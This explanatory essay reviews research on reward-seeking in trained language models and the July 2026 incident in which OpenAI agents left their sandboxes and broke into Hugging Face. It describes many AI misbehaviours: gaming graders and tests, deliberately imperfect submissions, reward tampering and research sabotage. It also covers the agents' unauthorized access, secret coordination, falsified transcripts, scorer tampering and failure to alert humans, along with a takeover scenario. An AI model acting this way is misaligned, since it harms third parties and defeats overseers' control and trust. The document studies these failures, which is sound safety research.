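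These probabilities account for the limited number of runs on each task, but not for other sources of error. The researchers trained each copy only once. When they repeated one training run five times on a smaller model with slightly different documents, the results stayed within 6 percentage points of one another. But the whole trend comes from a single reinforcement learning run of one model family.

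### Other explanations for the trend

The late checkpoint's reasoning also mentioned the documents more often. Among the longest pieces of reasoning on the ten morally loaded tasks, about 1% mentioned them in the early checkpoint and 11% in the late one. A model that recalls the documents more often will follow them more often, even if it is no more inclined to please the grader. To account for this, Højmark and colleagues counted only runs in which the model correctly recalled what one of the parties wanted. The average gap still almost certainly grew between the checkpoints. However, this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on each task, which weakens the check.

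When the checkpoints did mention the documents, they almost always mentioned the grader's preference and hardly ever anyone else's. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks, didn't recall that the leadership wanted double ones, and used single. When asked directly, the same checkpoints could usually say what the other party wanted. So in many runs the model may be recalling only the grader's preference, rather than weighing it against the developers' and choosing the grader's. The resulting code is the same either way, but a reminder of what the developers want might help only if the model had failed to recall it.

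The researchers also tried putting the conflicting preferences in the prompt. Both checkpoints then favoured the grader, but the late one did so no more than the early one, and less in many comparisons. The researchers trust the documents over the prompts, partly because the late checkpoint reasoned more about whether it was being tested and was generally worse at following instructions in a prompt. These are good reasons, but the researchers also discount the prompt results because they contradict the expected rise, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The evidence for the trend would be stronger if a second method also showed it.

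### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research had separately trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, to cheat. Both learned to do coding tasks by rewriting the tests that were supposed to check their work. A model could learn this as a narrow trick, without caring about graders in general. If so, documents about a grader's preferences about Python code should affect it no more than they affect the model it was trained from.

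They had considerably more. On short Python exercises, the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose as follows.

| Model | Before training to cheat | After training to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the cheats that these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them something broader. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that the gpt-oss model had learned to cheat more thoroughly than the Kimi model, which fits the difference in size. The result was less consistent on the Broken Promises tasks, where the Kimi model's gaps were smaller or negative, with wide margins of error.

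This makes it harder to separate specification gaming from the pursuit of reward. Turner is right that gaming a specification doesn't prove that a model pursues reward. But if training a model to game its tests also makes it more inclined to give graders what they want, then evidence of gaming should at least make us think it more likely that the model pursues reward.

The 33-point result for the original gpt-oss-120b is also relevant to o3. One reply to the study suggested that enough safety training might make a model follow the developers' preferences over the grader's. That may be true, but OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, and the model still tended to favour the grader's preferences. That training wasn't aimed at reward-seeking, so the result doesn't rule out a better remedy.

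### Grader awareness in other models

Højmark and colleagues cite three Anthropic system cards, which are documents about a model's abilities and risks, that report related behaviour in more recent models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in their reasoning about what a grader would probably check and shaped their answers to suit. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious".

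The evidence on Claude Fable 5 comes closest to showing cause and effect. As training went on, the model increasingly distinguished environments that were easy to cheat in from those that were hard to cheat in. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell. Anthropic described most of the changes as superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage, and saw no serious rise in misaligned behaviour.

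A model can know that a grader exists without acting to please it, just as a student can expect an exam and still study out of interest. The OpenAI team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), therefore treats Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. Those findings do show that the o3 checkpoints are not unusual in having some concept of a grader, which a model needs before beliefs about the grader can affect its behaviour.

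### Tampering and sabotage

Two earlier experiments tested more serious misconduct. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating. The first rewarded it for flattering users' political views, and a later one let it alter a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then tested whether the model would edit the code that calculated its reward, which it had never been able to do in training.

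The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also tried to hide the edit. Turner cites the experiment in support of his view, but he gives a count of 8 in about 33,000, which is close to the number of attempted cover-ups but too low for tampering as a whole. The correction makes little difference to his argument, since 45 cases are only about 0.14% of the trials.

A pure reward maximizer that understood the code and believed the edit would count would have made the edit nearly every time. The model almost never did, even after training that encouraged cheating. This is good evidence that it wasn't a reward maximizer, though it may sometimes have refrained only because it didn't notice the opportunity. The model also dates from 2024 and was trained with far less reinforcement learning than the models of 2026.

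In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported the second experiment in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real training environments, where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to do other harmful things, including pretending to be aligned, cooperating with malicious people and trying to sabotage the code of a safety research project.

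A pure reward maximizer would also have cheated on the coding tasks, but it would have had no reason to sabotage research unless it expected a reward for doing so. Anyone who modelled this system as a reward maximizer would therefore have missed the sabotage and underestimated the harm.

The remedy supports the same conclusion. The misconduct spread less when developers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. This shouldn't affect a pure reward maximizer, because permission doesn't change how much reward cheating earns. But if a model learns what kind of system it is from its own conduct, permission could give it less reason to conclude that it is a bad one. However, Højmark and colleagues cite later research in which inoculation still led to unwanted behaviour.

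### How the o3 results compare with Turner's criteria

Turner's first criterion concerns a choice between reward and the task. The 87% figure is above his 70% threshold, but it doesn't measure that choice. In the Broken Promises test, the model breaks its promise in order to finish the task, so honesty conflicts with both reward and the task.

Another of the team's tests is closer to what he had in mind. A user asks for an odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. In one transcript, a late checkpoint noticed this, ignored the user and answered 4. It pursued the reward instead of the task, but the team picked this transcript as an example, so it doesn't show that the model does this reliably. On the team's wider set of tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts.

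The o3 results do better on Turner's second criterion, that the behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning rather than from instructions or examples. The fictional documents changed what the checkpoints believed about the grader but contained no instruction to care about it. The growing gap suggests that the checkpoints learned to care about the grader during the original training run.

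The third criterion requires the model to try to influence the reward signal itself, which the main experiment gave it no opportunity to do. Some checkpoints looked for the grading script and read it, in up to a third of runs on some tests, but reading a script to find out what it rewards is different from changing it. So the study doesn't refute Turner's prediction, but it shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model much more sensitive to its grader than a collection of fixed habits would be.

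The experiment also doesn't show why the late checkpoint followed the grader. It might want reward for its own sake, or it might be a schemer, which wants to avoid modification so that it can pursue some other goal later. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking because they look the same while a grader is present. Redwood Research adds a third possibility, a model that wants each individual action reinforced, regardless of its total reward. Any of these models could have produced the 87% and the 9%.

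The method may also stop working on more capable models, which might realize that someone had planted their beliefs and hide their real preferences. The team searched about 80,000 runs for signs of this and found one clear case, in which a model trained to cheat wrote that its information about the grader might be a red herring. The search could detect only doubts that the models wrote down.

Planting beliefs in a model works for now, and every belief planted in the experiment was false. The late checkpoint kept or broke its promises to satisfy a grader that existed only in fictional documents. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that current frontier models sometimes also form false beliefs about their graders without anyone planting them.

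## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: agents with mistaken beliefs about their scorer

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted on a false belief about their scorer that nobody had planted. They were taking a hacking test and had already worked out how to compute the answers. But they thought the scorer would reject answers obtained that way, so they broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

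Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found during six days at OpenAI's offices.

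### The test and the message board

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag, which proves that it got in. Under the instructions, an agent fails if it gets the flag any other way. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access, but the sandboxes shared one service, which supplied software packages.

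Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The benchmark's developers estimate that in 30–40% of the target programs, the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 7 July. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in the package service and that other agents could read the folder names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to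 keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next morning the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the following day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack a day later.

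### The missing check

Within an hour of the first request for help, an agent suggested how the benchmark generates its flags. Another agent later captured a real flag and confirmed that it matched the one computed with that method. From then on, the agents could produce the right answer to any task, including the impossible ones.

But some of the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and its public code, which describe a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw. They concluded that another AI model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen a flag it had computed itself, because the transcript would show this.

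OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. Wijk and colleagues write that agents "could have achieved a perfect score simply by submitting their reverse-engineered flag". OpenAI calls the episode a "failed metagame" because the agents' work did not raise their score. The missing check may also explain why OpenAI's models had left only 22% of the tasks unsolved, although 30–40% were supposedly impossible. If the scorer accepted any correct flag, a model could pass an impossible task by an unintended route.

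The agents' mistake was reasonable, given what they had read in the paper and the instructions. It was also hard to correct, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so an agent that submitted a computed flag couldn't tell the others whether it had passed. Some agents tried to get round this by leaving small programs that would post to the board when the scorer ran. One revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found none that reported whether an answer had passed, though they couldn't determine how the last attempt turned out.

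The agents therefore worked on ways to deceive a check that didn't exist. They tried to replace the target software with an easier version, to falsify the record of their own actions, and to tamper with the scorer. They hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer made its decisions.

### How much doubt it takes

An agent didn't have to be certain of the check to keep going. Suppose it has a computed flag and believes with probability *b* that the scorer reads transcripts. If it submits at once, it expects to pass with probability 1 − *b*. If it keeps working, it has a probability *f* of finding a way to fool the check, but also a probability *d* that its run will end before it submits anything. Its chance of passing is then

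(1 − *d*)(1 − *b* + *bf*).

With invented values of 5% for *f* and 1% for *d*, the two choices compare as follows.

| Belief that the scorer reads transcripts (*b*) | Chance of passing if it submits now | Chance of passing if it keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 90% | 89.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 80.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.4% |

With these numbers, an agent whose only goal is to pass should keep working if *b* is above about 17%. A true belief would have stopped it only if held with some confidence.

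The risk *d* was real. Wijk and colleagues think that something outside the agents' control ended many of their runs at once on 12 July, probably before they could submit. If so, agents that had held a winning answer for days may have scored nothing because they were still trying to make it look legitimate. The investigators did not examine the ends of those runs to confirm this.

### Three agents compared

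The July agents behaved much like the mistaken score maximizer in the earlier four-action example, which overrated a break-in. The table compares them with two idealized agents that have the same skills.

| | Score maximizer with true beliefs | Adversary seeking damage | Agents observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | To pass its own test | To do as much damage as possible | Mostly to pass tests, their own or other agents' |
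| Belief about the scorer | Only the flag counts | Makes no difference | It also reads the transcript |
| What it does with a computed flag | Submits it | Ignores it and keeps attacking | Looks for a way to make it seem legitimate |
| What it does to Hugging Face | Nothing | Destroys or leaks whatever it can reach | Breaks in and searches for clues |
| Main harm | A false test result | The most its skills allow | A serious intrusion |

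The first agent would still have cheated, but OpenAI would probably have noticed, because a perfect score on a benchmark with so many impossible tasks is hard to believe. The adversary would have done more harm than the observed agents did. One of those agents had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but it chose not to do so because of the ethical risk, which would not have deterred an adversary.

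The idea that true beliefs would have prevented the attack is an inference from what the agents said they wanted, and neither investigation claims it. Of 100 sampled agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 said one reason was to get information about the scorer or access to it. The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work also seemed to lose interest once its helpers found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the test.

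True beliefs may not have prevented everything that went wrong. The agents had got onto the internet without permission before they read the benchmark's public code. Earlier, in May, an agent in a training run used someone's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a file it needed, according to OpenAI. In late June, agents took administrator control of the package service. OpenAI doesn't attribute either event to a mistake about the scorer. Correcting the belief would have removed the main stated reason for the July attack, but the agents would have been just as willing to break rules to complete a task.

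### High skill and a false belief

Either more accurate beliefs or less skill would probably have made these agents less harmful. The attack depended on finding security flaws that neither Hugging Face nor the maker of the package service knew about. A weaker agent with the same false belief would have tried to get the same information and failed.

| | Knows that only the flag counts | Thinks the scorer reads transcripts |
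|---|---|---|
| Too weak to break in | Submits a computed flag, if it can compute one | Wants clues about the scorer but can't reach Hugging Face |
| As skilled as the July agents | Submits a computed flag | Attacks Hugging Face |

Only the bottom right cell contains an attack. The July agents were highly competent but wrong about one crucial fact. Anyone who modelled them as perfect optimizers of the score would have assumed that they had the skill to break in and knew they didn't need to, and so would have predicted an inflated test score and no attack.

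The bound *M(c)* covers the attack if the evaluator includes it in *P(c)*. An evaluator could easily have left it out, because OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. For example, if an experiment ends one agent's run, only other agents can learn from it. An estimate based on one isolated agent would therefore have been too low for 1,200 agents with a message board.

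### Whose score the agents were working for

Much of what the agents did fits the reward-maximizer model. At least 20% showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts, and about 7% made the record show one command while they ran another, though only in small tests. They did this to fool the scorer. A schemer would have worried more about human readers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents rarely thought about hiding anything from people and openly wrote down their plans to cheat.

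But many of these agents took risks for one another, and reward maximizers are supposed to be selfish. Some volunteered to crash the software they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier copy would replace it. If none did, they had almost no chance of finishing their own task. Another agent tried to force its machine to restart because the others wanted to know what would happen. It never posted again, and its transcript ends just after the experiment.

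Other agents recruited volunteers, mostly among those with little computing budget left, and could be insistent. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent reminded it that it had no score to lose because it was poisoned, and that the result would save hundreds. The volunteer wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to keep its word. It decided to go ahead, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it did.

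Being poisoned made agents think they had little to lose from these sacrifices. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," another agent reasoned before agreeing to one. A selfish agent with an expected score of zero would neither lose nor gain by helping, and even a slight chance of passing would be a reason to refuse. The scorer would in fact have accepted the computed flag, so a poisoned agent that gave up its run lost a passing score.

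The agent that invented the programs for reporting on the scorer was less generous. It removed its own copy minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit, as a selfish score maximizer would. But Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents exploiting the work of others while contributing nothing, and explicit trades of favours were rare.

The agents' written reasons were also mixed. An AI model labelled the reasoning of the 100 agents in the sample and could give each agent several labels.

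| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may not show what drove it. If the labels are roughly right, helping others was often a secondary motive but rarely the main one.

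A few agents held back on ethical grounds. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another had access to someone's email account and asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent with email access complied. An agent that cared only about its score would have sent the email if it expected the email to help.

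Refusals were rare, however. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Most of the roughly 500 agents that used the board but never joined the attack were not active there at its height, so they don't count as refusing. Many of those that took part knew they were breaking the rules. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one reasoned.

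No agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. This is consistent with the reward-maximizer model, since nobody had offered a reward for reporting.

### Why they helped one another

OpenAI thinks the cooperation began with training. It trains some of its models to divide a task among several agents that communicate through an approved tool, and it believes the agents generalized from this to communicating in ways it had not allowed. Serious cases of unauthorized communication and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and training reinforced the probing. If this explanation is right, the agents helped one another out of learned habit, and we would expect them to help even when it didn't improve any agent's score. There is a little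 evidence of this, as one agent worked on a problem for another partly out of intellectual interest.

The agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. One coordinator sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognized it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Obedience would explain why so many agents accepted risky jobs, but it doesn't explain the coordinators' behavior or why some agents shared their discoveries before anyone asked.

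A third possibility is that the agents wanted good scores for every instance of the model, not just themselves. Almost all of them ran on the same model, and some had identical tasks. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and by giving up its run it can raise the chances of 300 others by a tenth of a percentage point each. The group would gain 0.3 expected passes and lose 0.02. An agent that counts every pass equally would make that trade, though a selfish one wouldn't. Such an agent would still be maximizing score, but it would be more dangerous than a selfish one because developers couldn't count on its instances to report one another.

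The agent that removed its own reporting program doesn't fit this third explanation well, since its information could have helped many others. A mixture of the three seems likely, but the transcripts can't show how much each contributed. Researchers might find out by telling the agents the truth about the scorer, removing all assignments from the board, or mixing in agents that run on a different model, and seeing whether the helping stops. Nobody, including OpenAI's own researchers, can currently run these experiments on the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it.

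### Limits of the investigation

For the same reason, Wijk and colleagues couldn't query that model. They could read what its agents had done and written, but couldn't test what the agents would have done with different beliefs. They also didn't examine OpenAI's explanation of the cooperation, because how the behaviour arose in training was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

Wijk and colleagues had an unusually full record. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. But many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The reviewing agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the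 agents they were reviewing. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators noticed no lies, but they are not confident that they would have noticed them.

The table of motives depends on an AI's reading of the transcripts, but the claim that computed flags would have passed does not, because OpenAI knows what its own scorer checks. If GPT-5.6 Sol made its fellow agents look better than they were, their real motives could be less altruistic and more deceptive than the table shows. The agents had also tampered with some of the transcripts. The investigators found only small and obvious tests, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to see.

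OpenAI also asked the outside investigators to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from that final week. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Some critics argue that an investigation on these terms shouldn't be called independent. The investigators acknowledge that they wanted to keep companies willing to invite outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

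### Cotra's own assessment

Cotra published her own, more alarming assessment the same week, and said she was not speaking for METR or her fellow investigators. She had expected to find that the agents wanted to steal answer keys. In the typical case publicly known six months earlier, a single agent edited its own tests so that they would pass. Compared with that, she wrote, the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

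In the takeover Cotra has in mind, agents set up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers, disable the systems that might detect it, and draw in newer and more capable models. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the hidden group gradually gains control of the company. Cotra thinks frontier agents will probably be able to take the first step within six months. She accepts that the July agents made little effort to hide from people, but thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer.

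Her joint report with Wijk and Greenblatt contains no such forecast and does not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot", but describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the test. One reader of Cotra's essay similarly suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that secret communication and deception happened to help.

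"50% of the way" is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring it. The incident is good evidence for part of what worries Cotra. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days, and some passed unfinished work to successors before their runs ended. There is less evidence that they had goals beyond the test. An agent that cares only about its own score gains nothing from an operation that continues after its run ends, but an agent working for the group might.

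Events between 13 and 19 July could help to settle this. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, which is close to the first step in Cotra's scenario. But the investigators had no transcripts from those days and couldn't find out why the agents wanted the access.
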